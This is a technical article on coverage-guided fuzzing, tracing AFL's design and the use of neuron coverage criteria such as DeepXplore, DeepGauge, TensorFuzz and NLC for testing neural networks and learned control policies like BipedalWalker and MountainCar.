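# Coverage-guided fuzzing of learned control policies

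## How coverage-guided fuzzing works, and what a learned policy is

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on a large number of automatically generated inputs and checking for failures. The name comes from Fuzz, a program that Barton Miller and his colleagues built in the early 1990s to find out how reliable the standard UNIX tools were. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input exercises, stores the inputs that reach new parts, and alters the stored inputs to make the next ones.

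Coverage-guided fuzzing has found hundreds of significant bugs in widely used software. Since 2022, researchers have also tried it on control policies, which are functions, usually neural networks, that perform tasks such as driving a simulated car or moving a simulated robot's legs. The method is hard to apply to them because it relies on features of ordinary code that neural networks mostly lack.

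### The loop of American Fuzzy Lop

Most of the later work starts from American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in November 2013. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, says AFL's success led to a generation of research into why it worked. The user supplies a program and at least one sample input. Each stored input is called a seed, and the full set of seeds is called the corpus. AFL then repeats the following steps until it is stopped.

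1. It chooses a seed from the corpus.
2. It mutates the seed: it flips some bits, adds a small number to a byte, deletes or copies a block, or splices two seeds together.
3. It runs the program on the mutant and records the edges that the run takes through the code.
4. It compares those edges with the ones that earlier runs took.
5. If an edge is new, the mutant joins the corpus as a seed. Otherwise AFL throws the mutant away.
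6. If the program crashes, AFL saves the input for a person to look at.

An edge is a jump from one block of straight-line code to another. AFL records edges by inserting a few instructions at every branch point when the user compiles the program, which is called instrumentation. The inserted code is shown in *Technical Details*, the white paper for the original AFL, now hosted by AFL++, the community project that continues it. Each block has a random number, fixed at compile time. On entering a block, the program combines that number with the number of the block it just left to get a position in a 64-kilobyte array, and adds one to the byte there. A one-bit shift gives the jump from A to B a different position from the jump from B to A. After the run, the array records which edges the input took and roughly how often. Two edges sometimes share a byte, but in a program with 10,000 branches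 only about 7% of edges do.

Recording edges gives more information than recording blocks. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks by different edges, so AFL treats the second as new. AFL deliberately ignores runs that only combine known edges in a new order, because a program with loops has an enormous number of possible paths, whereas the usual targets have between 2,000 and 10,000 discoverable branch points. It also sorts the number of times a run takes each edge into eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7 and so on, up to 128 or more). AFL therefore keeps an input that makes a loop run twice instead of once, but not one that only raises the count from 47 to 48.

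The white paper also compares guided fuzzing with blind mutation. The target was GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files, and the only seed was a dummy text file. Blind mutation reached 265 edges in a comparable number of cycles. Guidance by edge coverage raised that to 2,070, and the full AFL scheme with its counts reached 2,597. The gap was much smaller in a second trial, which began from a valid edit file and allowed only simple sequential mutations. Blind mutation reached 1,409 edges there and AFL reached 2,040. The full scheme found one crash in that trial, and blind fuzzing found none. These two small trials, run by the tool's author on one program, suggest that guidance matters most when the starting material is poor.

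### A parser with three checks

A small example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that a parser for image files contains a fault that fires only when the file begins with the letters GIF, and that the parser checks them one at a time:

```
if data[0] == 'G':
    if data[1] == 'I':
        if data[2] == 'F':
            read past the end of a buffer    # the fault
```

A blind tester who draws all three bytes at random needs 256 × 256 × 256 = 16,777,216 tries on average to trigger the fault. Near misses do not help. A file that starts with GIX and a file that starts with QQQ both fail to crash the program, so the tester cannot tell that GIX is closer.

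Suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from one seed with all three bytes wrong, and each mutation sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value. The chance that a mutation puts a G in first place is 1/3 × 1/256, or 1 in 768. When it does, the program takes a new edge and the fuzzer keeps the mutant as a seed. The chance that a mutation of that seed adds the I is again 1 in 768, and the chance of then adding the F is the same. The expected total is 3 × 768 = 2,304 tries, about 7,300 times fewer than blind search needs.

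The advantage grows quickly with the number of checks. For *n* bytes the blind cost is 256ⁿ and the guided cost is 256*n*². With six checks, a tester who manages 10,000 runs a second would wait about 890 years for the blind search and less than a second for the guided one. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, a paper of 2016, do the sum for four letters, with a program that crashes on the word "bad!". They get 4 × 2¹⁰, or about 4,000 tries, for a well-run guided fuzzer. Blind search needs 2³². (The paper puts the difference at five orders of magnitude, but 2³² divided by 2¹² is about a million, so it should be six.)

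An actual run is messier. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a textbook chapter with runnable code, tries both approaches on the same four-letter program, with 30,000 inputs each and the seed "good". The blind mutator passed only the first check. The guided fuzzer ended with a corpus of "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", so it had passed three of the four checks but had not produced the crash. Its mutations also insert and delete characters, and it applies several at once, so it often disrupts letters that were already correct.

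Coverage helps here because the parser checks one byte at a time, so each additional correct byte takes a new edge. If the programmer had compared all three bytes in a single instruction, a partial match would take no new edge, the fuzzer would not keep that input, and it would need roughly as many attempts as blind fuzzing.

### What makes edge coverage a good signal

Edge coverage is discrete because a run either takes an edge or does not. The tool can therefore decide whether a run is new without a threshold or a distance measure, and the corpus stays at a manageable size. AFL++ gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 seeds for most targets.

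Coverage can also be recorded with very little slowdown, depending on the method. *Full-speed Fuzzing* (Nagy and Hicks, 2018) measured the slowdown on eight programs. It averaged 36% when AFL could insert its instructions at compile time, and 612% when AFL had only the finished binary and had to run it inside an emulator. On most of the programs fewer than 1 input in 10,000 increased coverage, so nearly all of this recording was wasted. Nagy and Hicks cut the average overhead to 0.3% by making the program signal only when it enters code that no earlier input has reached. But even a 36% slowdown is small compared with a saving of several thousandfold, and the runs are fast enough that a tester can discard nearly all of them. *FuzzerGym* (Drozd and Wagner, 2018) reports an average of about 10,000 runs a second over a day of fuzzing, or roughly a billion tests, and more than 112,000 a second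 sustained for several minutes on the image library libpng.

Finally, coverage is necessary to expose a bug, because a faulty line cannot cause a failure unless it runs. Inputs that never get past the letter F in the parser above cannot expose the bad read behind it. Coverage is not sufficient, though. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that an input can run the faulty line without triggering the failure, and that a failure is of no use if nothing detects it. Coverage also saturates, so the fuzzer gets little further feedback once it has reached all the code it can.

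Böhme (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran 10 fuzzers for 23 hours on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found. But the two measures did not agree well on which fuzzer was best, and the fuzzer that covered the most code could find the fewest bugs. So even on ordinary software, where all three properties hold, coverage is a good guide for the search but is less reliable for ranking fuzzers.

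### Energy and the oracle

The figure of 2,304 tries assumed that every mutation went to the newest seed, but a fuzzer has no way to identify the promising seed in advance. If it picked evenly among the stored seeds, the second letter would take twice 768 tries and the third letter three times 768, for a total of 4,608, because a single-byte change to a seed without the G can never produce GI. A seed's energy is the weight that determines how often the fuzzer chooses it for mutation. Blind fuzzers treat all seeds alike, as *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) explains, while AFL gives more energy to seeds that run fast, cover a lot and were created late.

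That rule still wastes a great deal of effort. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled file, and counted how many inputs went down each path. A tenth of the paths had received between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs apiece, and 30% had received exactly one. Inputs on the crowded paths are often malformed files that the program rejects straight away. The authors' modified version, AFLFast, therefore ties a seed's energy *p* to how crowded its path is:

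*p* = min( (α/β) · 2ˢ / *f*, *M* )

Here α is the energy that AFL would have given the seed, β is a constant greater than one, *s* is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, *f* is the number of generated inputs that took the same path, and *M* is a cap on the energy. A new seed starts with little energy. Until it reaches the cap, its energy grows exponentially with *s* and is inversely proportional to *f*. In 24-hour trials, AFLFast found three previously unreported vulnerabilities that AFL missed, and found six others about seven times faster than AFL. AFLFast makes the same mutations as AFL and uses the same test to decide which mutants to keep, so the whole gain came from the choice of seeds.

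The oracle is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. AFL counts a crash or a hang as a failure. Testers don't have to work out this rule for each program, because hardly any program should crash on any input. But many bugs show no outward sign. *SpecFuzz* (2019) notes that testers often combine fuzzing with checks for internal memory errors for this reason. The bad read in the GIF parser, for example, would probably return a stray value, and the program would keep running. AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that checks memory accesses, stops the program at the bad read, causing a crash that the fuzzer can record.

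### Policies, episodes and a walking robot

Unlike a parser, which reads its input once and finishes, a control policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward. When the system is in state *s* and the agent (whatever does the acting) takes action *a*, the transition rule gives the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the next state is *s*′, and the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) is a number that scores the step. "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The MDP describes the system under test, whereas the Markov model used by Böhme and colleagues describes how the fuzzer moves from path to path.

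A policy, written π, is a function that maps what the agent observes to an action. An episode is one run of the policy from an initial state *s*₀. At each step, the policy outputs an action and the simulator moves to the next state and returns a reward, until a stopping rule applies. The episode's state sequence is *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards.

One example is BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross rough ground without falling. It belongs to Gymnasium, a public library of practice tasks for learning agents. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* page, the robot starts upright at the left end of the terrain with its knees slightly bent. The observation consists of 24 numbers: the angle and speeds of the body, the positions and speeds of the four joints, whether each leg is touching the ground, and ten distance readings from a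 simulated laser. The action is four numbers between −1 and 1, one motor speed for each hip and knee. The robot earns reward for moving forward, a little over 300 points for the whole course. It loses a small amount for turning the motors and 100 points for falling. The episode ends when the body touches the ground or the robot passes the far end. The gentle version has slightly uneven ground and a limit of 1,600 steps, while the "hardcore" version has ladders, stumps and pitfalls and a limit of 2,000.

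The policy's observation contains only part of the simulator's state. It includes no coordinates, and its only information about the ground ahead comes from ten laser readings. Only the full state, which includes the whole terrain, has the Markov property. Two different states can therefore give the policy the same observation and still lead to different outcomes.

Developers usually train such a policy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network's weights over many episodes to raise the expected total reward. They don't write a rule for when to lift the left knee, so a mistake about pitfalls isn't in any particular line of code. The network runs the same arithmetic on good and bad steps, so code coverage reveals little about its behavior. Testing such a policy is different from using reinforcement learning to steer an ordinary fuzzer, as Drozd and Wagner did when they trained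 a network to choose mutations.

A policy with a high average reward can still fall. An older version of the task, Gym's *BipedalWalker v2*, defined "solving" it as an average reward of 300 over 100 consecutive trials. A policy that earns 310 points on 98 of those trials and falls at the start of the other two, for about −100 each, averages about 301.8 and so solves the task. A tester is looking for those two falls, which count as crashes. In this setting, a crash is a run that the oracle marks as failed, such as a fall or a simulated car's collision, even though the software keeps running without error.

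Runs also take far longer. If one simulation step took a millisecond, an episode of 1,600 steps would last 1.6 seconds. A conventional fuzzer at 10,000 runs a second would test 16,000 inputs in that time. Throughput, the number of test episodes run in a fixed time, therefore matters much more for policies than for parsers, and any novelty measure that takes time to compute reduces it.

The last distinction is how much access the tester has to the target. For ordinary programs, black-box fuzzing only runs the program, while white-box fuzzing analyses the code and solves for inputs that satisfy its conditions. AFL is called grey-box because it reads a light record of each run but does no deeper analysis. With a policy, black-box access lets a tester set up an episode and watch the states, actions and rewards. White-box access adds the network's weights, the activation of each neuron on a given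 observation, and the gradients that show how a small change in the observation would alter the action. Black-box methods have the advantage of working on any policy that a simulator can run, however it was built. But a tester who wants a counterpart to a program's edges inside the network has to look at the neurons, which is where the first attempts to replace code coverage started.

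## Why code coverage fails for a neural network, and the rise and decline of neuron coverage, 2017–2021

Code coverage helps a tester only when different inputs run different code. Ordinary programs meet that condition because programmers write decisions as branches, but in a neural network the decisions are arithmetic. For example, the program below returns 1, meaning "brake", when a reading *x* is above 3. The network below it computes almost the same function.

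```
def program(x):
    if x > 3:
        return 1        # brake
    else:
        return 0        # carry on

def network(x):
    h1 = max(0, 100*x - 300)
    h2 = max(0, 100*x - 301)
    return h1 - h2
```

The lines for h1 and h2 each define a neuron. Each neuron multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network returns 0 when *x* is 3 or less, because both neurons output zero, and 1 when *x* is 3.01 or more, because h1 then exceeds h2 by exactly 1. The two functions differ only when *x* is between 3 and 3.01.

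A test with *x* = 2 runs one of the program's two branches, and a coverage report shows that the "brake" branch has never run. The same test runs every line of the network's code, so coverage reaches 100% even though the network has never braked. Real networks have thousands or millions of neurons, but the computer still carries out the same multiplications for every input. Each max includes a comparison, but numerical libraries usually implement it with an instruction that doesn't jump, so AFL would record no new edge.

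*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 neural networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), general photographs (ImageNet), driving video, PDF files and Android apps. For each network, ten randomly chosen test inputs ran 100% of the lines of Python code, and for most networks a single input was enough. The share of neurons that the same ten inputs drove above a threshold of 0.75 ranged from only 0.3% in ResNet50, an image classifier with 94,059 neurons, to 33.1% in LeNet-4, a digit reader with 148.

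That comparison rules out code coverage as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. It is much weaker evidence for using neuron coverage instead, because any measure with many items to cover starts out low, and a low score does not show that activating the remaining neurons would reveal faults.

### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold *t*:

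NC(*T*) = |{ *n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T* }| / |*N*|

Here *N* is the set of neurons, *T* is the set of test inputs, and out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all *x*", but the text around it and the experiments require "at least one". When a network's layers have outputs on different scales, Pei and colleagues first rescale each layer so that its least active neuron gets 0 and its most active gets 1.

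Suppose that a network has four neurons, A to D, that the threshold is 0.5, and that three inputs arrive in turn:

| Input | A | B | C | D | Neurons above 0.5 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | A, C | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A, C | 50% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | B | 75% |

A fuzzer that used neuron coverage the way AFL uses edges would keep inputs 1 and 3, discard input 2, and keep looking for an input that activates D. But the result depends on the activation threshold, a setting that program edges don't need. At 0.75, the three inputs cover only A, or 25% of the neurons. At 0, they cover all four, and the search ends after input 2.

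Neuron coverage is still the closest equivalent to branch coverage for a network. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, x), which acts as an "if" that checks whether x is positive. With a threshold of zero, the neuron counts as covered once that condition has been true at least once.

Pei and colleagues did not fuzz with this measure. DeepXplore is a white-box tool that computes gradients, and it works on several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input that all of them classify alike, say a photograph of a car, and picks one network *j* and one neuron *n* that no test has yet activated. It then changes the image step by step so as to increase

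Σ*ᵢ*≠*ⱼ* *Fᵢ*(*x*)[car] − λ₁ *Fⱼ*(*x*)[car] + λ₂ *fₙ*(*x*)

where *Fᵢ*(*x*)[car] is the probability that network *i* assigns to "car" and *fₙ*(*x*) is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms push network *j* away from the others' answer, and the last pushes the idle neuron over the threshold. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the aims against each other. Limits on the changes keep the image plausible, for example by allowing only a uniform shift in brightness. When the networks disagree, the tool records a failure, so nobody has to label the image by hand. In one such case a driving network that had correctly steered left turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy of the same picture.

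DeepXplore found thousands of disagreements, but it is not clear that the coverage term helped it find them. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 digit images with the term off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1), and repeated the comparison three times. Turning the term on raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point. The number of disagreements fell each time, from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680, and from 734 to 658, while diversity rose by between 7% and 30%. Pei and colleagues consider this the better outcome because a tool can produce any number of failing images by making tiny changes to one that already fails. But they measure diversity by how much the pixels of the failing images changed from the original, and a larger change need not mean a different fault.

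In LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, while two images of different digits shared only 46. This suggests that activations carry information about the kind of input, but it doesn't follow that tests which activate more neurons will reveal more kinds of mistake.

Their own motivating example shows the problem. They imagine a classifier of cars and faces that has one neuron for "nose" and one for "red", and that mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. An ordinary face activates the first neuron and an ordinary red car activates the second, so after those two tests the clown adds no neuron coverage. The fault depends on the two neurons being active together, but neuron coverage counts each neuron on its own.

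### Finer criteria and the first fuzzers

Ma and colleagues tried to make the measure more detailed with DeepGauge, a 2018 set of criteria. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) sets out the definitions of these criteria. Most of the criteria start by recording each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data.

- *k*-multisection neuron coverage divides that range into *k* equal sections and gives the share of all sections, over all neurons, that the tests touch.
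- Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the range. It gives the share of the regions below the lowest and above the highest training output that some test reaches.
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the regions above the highest output.
- Top-*k* neuron coverage ignores the range, and gives the share of neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer at least once.

If neuron A in the table above had a training range of 0 to 1 and *k* were 10, its outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 would fall in three of the ten sections. Input 2, which plain neuron coverage discards, would count as new.

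Other researchers borrowed a stricter standard from aviation software, where testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one criterion based on this standard, sign-sign coverage. A pair of neurons in neighbouring layers is covered when a change of sign in the first has changed the sign of the second, independently of the other neurons.

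With such measures, AFL's loop could run on a neural network. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) was, as far as its authors knew, the first attempt. It dropped the checklist of neurons. Its fuzzer treats the activations that an input produces as a vector, finds the nearest stored vector from earlier inputs, and keeps the new input if the distance between the two exceeds a limit, which the tester still has to choose. In the example, inputs 1 and 2 are 0.2 apart, and inputs 1 and 3 are about 1.05 apart. With the limit at 0.5, the fuzzer keeps inputs 1 and 3. With the limit at 0.1 it keeps all three, and with the limit at 1.1 it keeps only the first. This rule takes account of combinations of activations, because the fuzzer discards an input only if its whole vector is close to a stored one.

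DeepHunter, a fuzzer for image classifiers that followed in 2019, stayed closer to AFL. It runs the same loop on images, keeping a mutant if it increases coverage under a neuron criterion, such as one of DeepGauge's. Flipping random bits would soon turn a photograph into noise, so DeepHunter only makes changes that should preserve the image's meaning, such as a small rotation or a shift in brightness. This restriction also supplies the oracle. A slightly rotated cat is still a cat, so if the network's answer changes, the run counts as a failure. By 2019, every part of the loop had a counterpart for neural networks, but it was still unclear whether the coverage signal was useful.

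### Too few categories or too many

If a coverage signal counts hardly any input as new, the fuzzer soon stops getting feedback. The feedback is also useless if nearly every input counts as new, because the fuzzer then keeps everything. Edge coverage avoids both problems on most programs, and testers don't have to tune it because the programmer fixed the number of branches when writing the code.

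Plain neuron coverage reaches its maximum too early, while there are still failures to find. Pei and colleagues reached 100% at a threshold of zero for every network they tested, using between 6 seeds (for the PDF networks) and 35 (for ImageNet). The runs took between 7 seconds and a little over 3 minutes on a laptop. For the three image datasets, they excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. On the ImageNet networks, 35 seeds were enough to activate every neuron included in the measurement, but the tool produced between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements when given 2,000 seeds.

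Raising the activation threshold lowers neuron coverage, but the tester chooses the threshold, and nothing in a network determines which coverage figure is the true one. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured eight networks on sets of 100 ordinary images. With the same networks and images, average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75.

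Criteria that count combinations of neurons have the opposite problem. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so *n* neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰ for the 268 neurons of LeNet-5. Some patterns can't occur. In the braking network at the start of this section, h2 is never on while h1 is off, so the two neurons give three patterns instead of four. A single layer of *n* neurons that reads *d* numbers can show at most C(*n*,0) + C(*n*,1) + … + C(*n*,*d*) patterns, where C(*n*,*i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. This limit helps only when *d* is tiny. It is still more than 10³³ for a layer of 256 neurons reading BipedalWalker's 24 observations. Nearly every input would produce a new pattern, so the fuzzer would keep nearly every mutant, which amounts to blind search with a very large corpus.

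AFL avoids the equivalent problem by ignoring runs that only put known edges in a new order. DeepGauge's sections are a similar compromise, but the number per neuron, *k*, is again up to the tester. One input touches at most one section of each neuron, so a suite needs at least *k* inputs to cover them all. With *k* at 1,000, ResNet50 has 94 million sections, while AFL's usual targets have 2,000 to 10,000 branch points. A very small change to an image will probably push some neuron into an untouched section, even if nothing of interest has happened.

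*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short conference paper, reported preliminary experiments on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a network answer wrongly. Under finely divided criteria, these inputs appeared throughout the space, while natural samples were very sparse. The paper concludes that the failures that earlier tools found probably came from searching for adversarial inputs rather than from high coverage. DeepXplore fits that description, since two of the three terms in its objective reward disagreement between networks.

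### The test on image classifiers

In the most systematic of these studies, Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They used four classifiers of digits, two classifiers of small colour photographs and two networks that steer a car from a camera image. The networks ranged from 478 to 563,210 neurons. They generated failing inputs with two standard adversarial attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases a network's error as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small change that causes an error.

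They then added a term to each attack that penalises uneven activity within a layer. This pushes idle neurons to fire and so raises neuron coverage, and the weight on the term controls how strongly. By varying that weight, the layer and the settings of the attacks, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For every suite they recorded the neuron coverage at four thresholds and the share of images on which the attack succeeded, which they took as the measure of defects found. (For the steering networks they sorted the angles into 25 bins of two degrees, so that a wrong bin could count as an error.)

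Across eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, only two of the 64 correlations between neuron coverage and defects were strongly positive. Most should have been if coverage were a good guide to defects. The two, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same ten-layer digit network under the CW attack. A five-layer network of the same type gave −0.23 and −0.18 under the same attack and at the same thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and eight were undefined. Average attack success fell from 65% with no coverage term to 53% when the term had a weight of 1, and to 35% at the heaviest weight.

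More coverage also made the tests worse in other ways. Only one of 64 correlations linked higher coverage to more realistic images, and 44 linked it to less realistic ones. Three linked it to a more even spread of the network's answers over the classes. In one trial on digits, Harel-Canada and colleagues began with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. Afterwards the network labelled 45% of the images as an 8. Images of an 8 already activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make every image look like an 8.

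The study shows that neuron coverage is a poor target when generating inputs, but it is less direct evidence that coverage is a poor filter for choosing which inputs to keep. The added coverage term competes with the attack for the same small budget of pixel changes, so some loss of attack success was to be expected whatever the term rewarded. A fuzzer checks coverage only after it has made a mutant, to decide whether to keep it. Harel-Canada and colleagues report correlations and warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but they do not call the measure useless.

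Yan, Tao and colleagues provided evidence on the filter in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). They generated tests with DeepHunter, which uses coverage to decide what to keep, and retrained networks on the results. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, the networks' quality did not rise with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than PGD, which doesn't use coverage. PGD has the advantage of following the network's gradients, but this matters little in practice because a tester with access to the neurons also has access to the gradients. A year earlier, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had reported the finding stated in its title.

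### The test on a reinforcement-learning agent

All of these studies dealt with networks that process one input at a time. Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) extended the question to policies in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* They used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to get over the right-hand slope. The state consists of the car's position and speed. Each step loses one point, reaching the goal earns ten, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

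Trujillo and colleagues took two published agents, here called A and B, with different layouts. Both were deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-run reward of each available action so that the agent can pick the highest. They trained each agent for five rounds of 1,000 episodes and ran 20 test episodes after every training episode that reached the goal. They logged which neurons were active at each step, then computed coverage at a single moment and cumulative coverage since the start, for the whole network and for each layer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey, lists these measures as criteria made specifically for deep reinforcement learning.

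Cumulative coverage during training averaged 95% for agent A and 86% for agent B, but agent A reached the goal in 42% of test episodes and agent B in 77%. The correlation between coverage and reward was −0.06 for A and −0.56 for B. For single layers it ranged from −0.36 to 0.02 in A and from −0.62 to −0.12 in B. Trujillo and colleagues concluded that good coverage does not necessarily mean success at the task.

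People have since cited this result as evidence against neuron coverage in testing, and *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) gives it as one reason to doubt that the measure helps generate tests for such systems. The study bears on that point only loosely, because it compares coverage with reward, whereas a tester wants to know whether coverage leads to failures, which are the episodes with low reward. Taken at face value, agent B's correlation of −0.56 would even count in favour of coverage, since the episodes that activated more neurons tended to have lower reward. I would not rely on that reading either, because the sample is two agents on a task with two state variables. The study does show early saturation for policies, because ordinary training episodes, with no attempt to seek out new behaviour, had already activated nearly all of agent A's neurons.

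### Replies and re-examinations up to 2026

Defenders of coverage have answered in two ways, one of which is that its critics judged it by the wrong standard. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are separate properties, even in ordinary software. A single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a full suite that triggers none. Likewise, a suite of only adversarial images may find many errors but leave most normal behaviour untested, so we should not expect it to have high coverage.

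This is a fair defence of coverage as a measure of how much a tester has tried. It is a weaker defence of coverage-guided fuzzing, which keeps novel inputs because they are expected to lead to failures more often than other inputs. There is good evidence that they do in ordinary programs, including the strong correlation Böhme found between code covered and bugs found. No comparable result supports neuron coverage, although Harel-Canada and colleagues mention preliminary evidence from DeepTest, a tool for testing steering networks, that it is linked to defects.

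The other reply is that the early criteria were crude and a better one would work. The leading candidate is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023. Without using a threshold, it measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons spread over the whole test suite and how they vary together. A layer's score is the sum of the absolute values of all the variances and covariances, divided by the square of the number of neurons. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. In the paper's experiments, NLC did better than the older criteria.

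Kim and colleagues found that dropping the threshold has hidden drawbacks. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the tester has run more tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the order of the tests matters. The score rises from 25 to 62.5 if the ±5 pair runs first, but reaches 100 and stays there if the ±10 pair does. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop, and one layer with large outputs can outweigh all the others.

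Thresholded criteria do not have this fault, because once a test has activated a neuron, no later test can undo it. The choice between the two is another form of the dilemma between coarse and fine criteria. A threshold gives the tester a stable count of arbitrary units, while removing it gives a faithful description that does not behave like a count. Kim and colleagues do accept that a score such as NLC could still steer an automatic test generator, and they do not object to the experiments in which Yuan and colleagues used it that way. For a fuzzer, this concession matters more than the criticism, since a fuzzer needs a signal for deciding which inputs to keep and can do without a percentage.

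Work on the criteria continues with *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts them by what they count and how much computation they need, with the aim of applying them to language models. The amount of computation varies enormously. For sign-sign coverage, it grows with the number of pairs of tests times the square of the number of neurons. That square alone is around 3 × 10¹¹ for the larger photograph classifiers that Harel-Canada and colleagues used.

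### Neuron coverage as a guide for testing policies

Edge coverage works as a guide because it is discrete, takes little computation to record and is necessary for exposing a bug. Neuron coverage, at least in its simple form, also takes little computation to record. The network computes every activation anyway, and comparing each with a threshold adds little time, especially next to what a physics simulator needs for one step of an episode. But neuron coverage is discrete only because the tester chooses a threshold, and that choice can greatly change the measured coverage, as Harel-Canada and colleagues' figures of 85.6% and 1.2% show.

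Necessity is lost altogether, and I think this is the more serious failure. A bug can hide in code that no test has run, but a network has no such places. Suppose that training had gone slightly wrong and the braking network had learned 3.5 as its limit instead of 3:

```
h1 = max(0, 100*x - 350)
h2 = max(0, 100*x - 351)
```

The test *x* = 2 leaves both neurons off, and *x* = 5 turns both on. The network passes both tests, which together give 100% neuron coverage, but it fails to brake at *x* = 3.2. Both neurons output exactly zero there, as they do at *x* = 2, so no criterion in this section based on neuron outputs can distinguish the failing input from the passing one. Dividing DeepGauge's sections more finely would not help, and TensorFuzz would measure a distance of zero and discard the failing input. In a larger network some other neuron would probably respond to the difference, but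 this is not guaranteed, as it is for code.

Policies add difficulties that image classifiers do not have. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022), the first black-box fuzzer for models that solve Markov decision processes, does not build on white-box methods because testers often cannot see inside the policy in practice. For example, a company may supply a driving model that testers can run but not inspect, so they cannot use any measure that requires access to its neurons.

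Their other reason is that the tester of a policy has no gradient to follow from a crash back to the starting positions. DeepXplore can follow a gradient from the output back to the image because everything between them is one differentiable function. With a policy, the tester chooses an initial state and the crash comes perhaps a hundred steps later. At each step, the simulator moves the vehicles, checks for contacts and passes new observations to the policy. These transitions are complex and not differentiable, so there is no simple way to write the kind of objective that DeepXplore maximises.

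Pang and colleagues examined neuron activations after fuzzing and found that those from crash runs formed separate clusters from those in normal runs. They used the activations to detect failures that the fuzzer had already found. They guided the fuzzer with the reward and the sequence of states, which a tester can observe from outside the network.

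## What counts as a test and as a failure when the system is a policy

Before a fuzzer can use rewards and state sequences, the tester has to decide what one test is and which runs count as failures. For an image classifier, a test is one image and a failure is a wrong label. For a policy, a test is an episode of perhaps several hundred decisions, and a wrong decision may do no harm.

### Wrong decisions and crashes

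Nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every view of every road. Software testers call this the oracle problem. A common workaround is metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's outputs relate to each other instead of comparing each one with a known answer. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a factorial function. A tester who doesn't know the value of 20! can still check that the program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20. A program that returned zero for every input would also pass this check. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, notes that satisfying such a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

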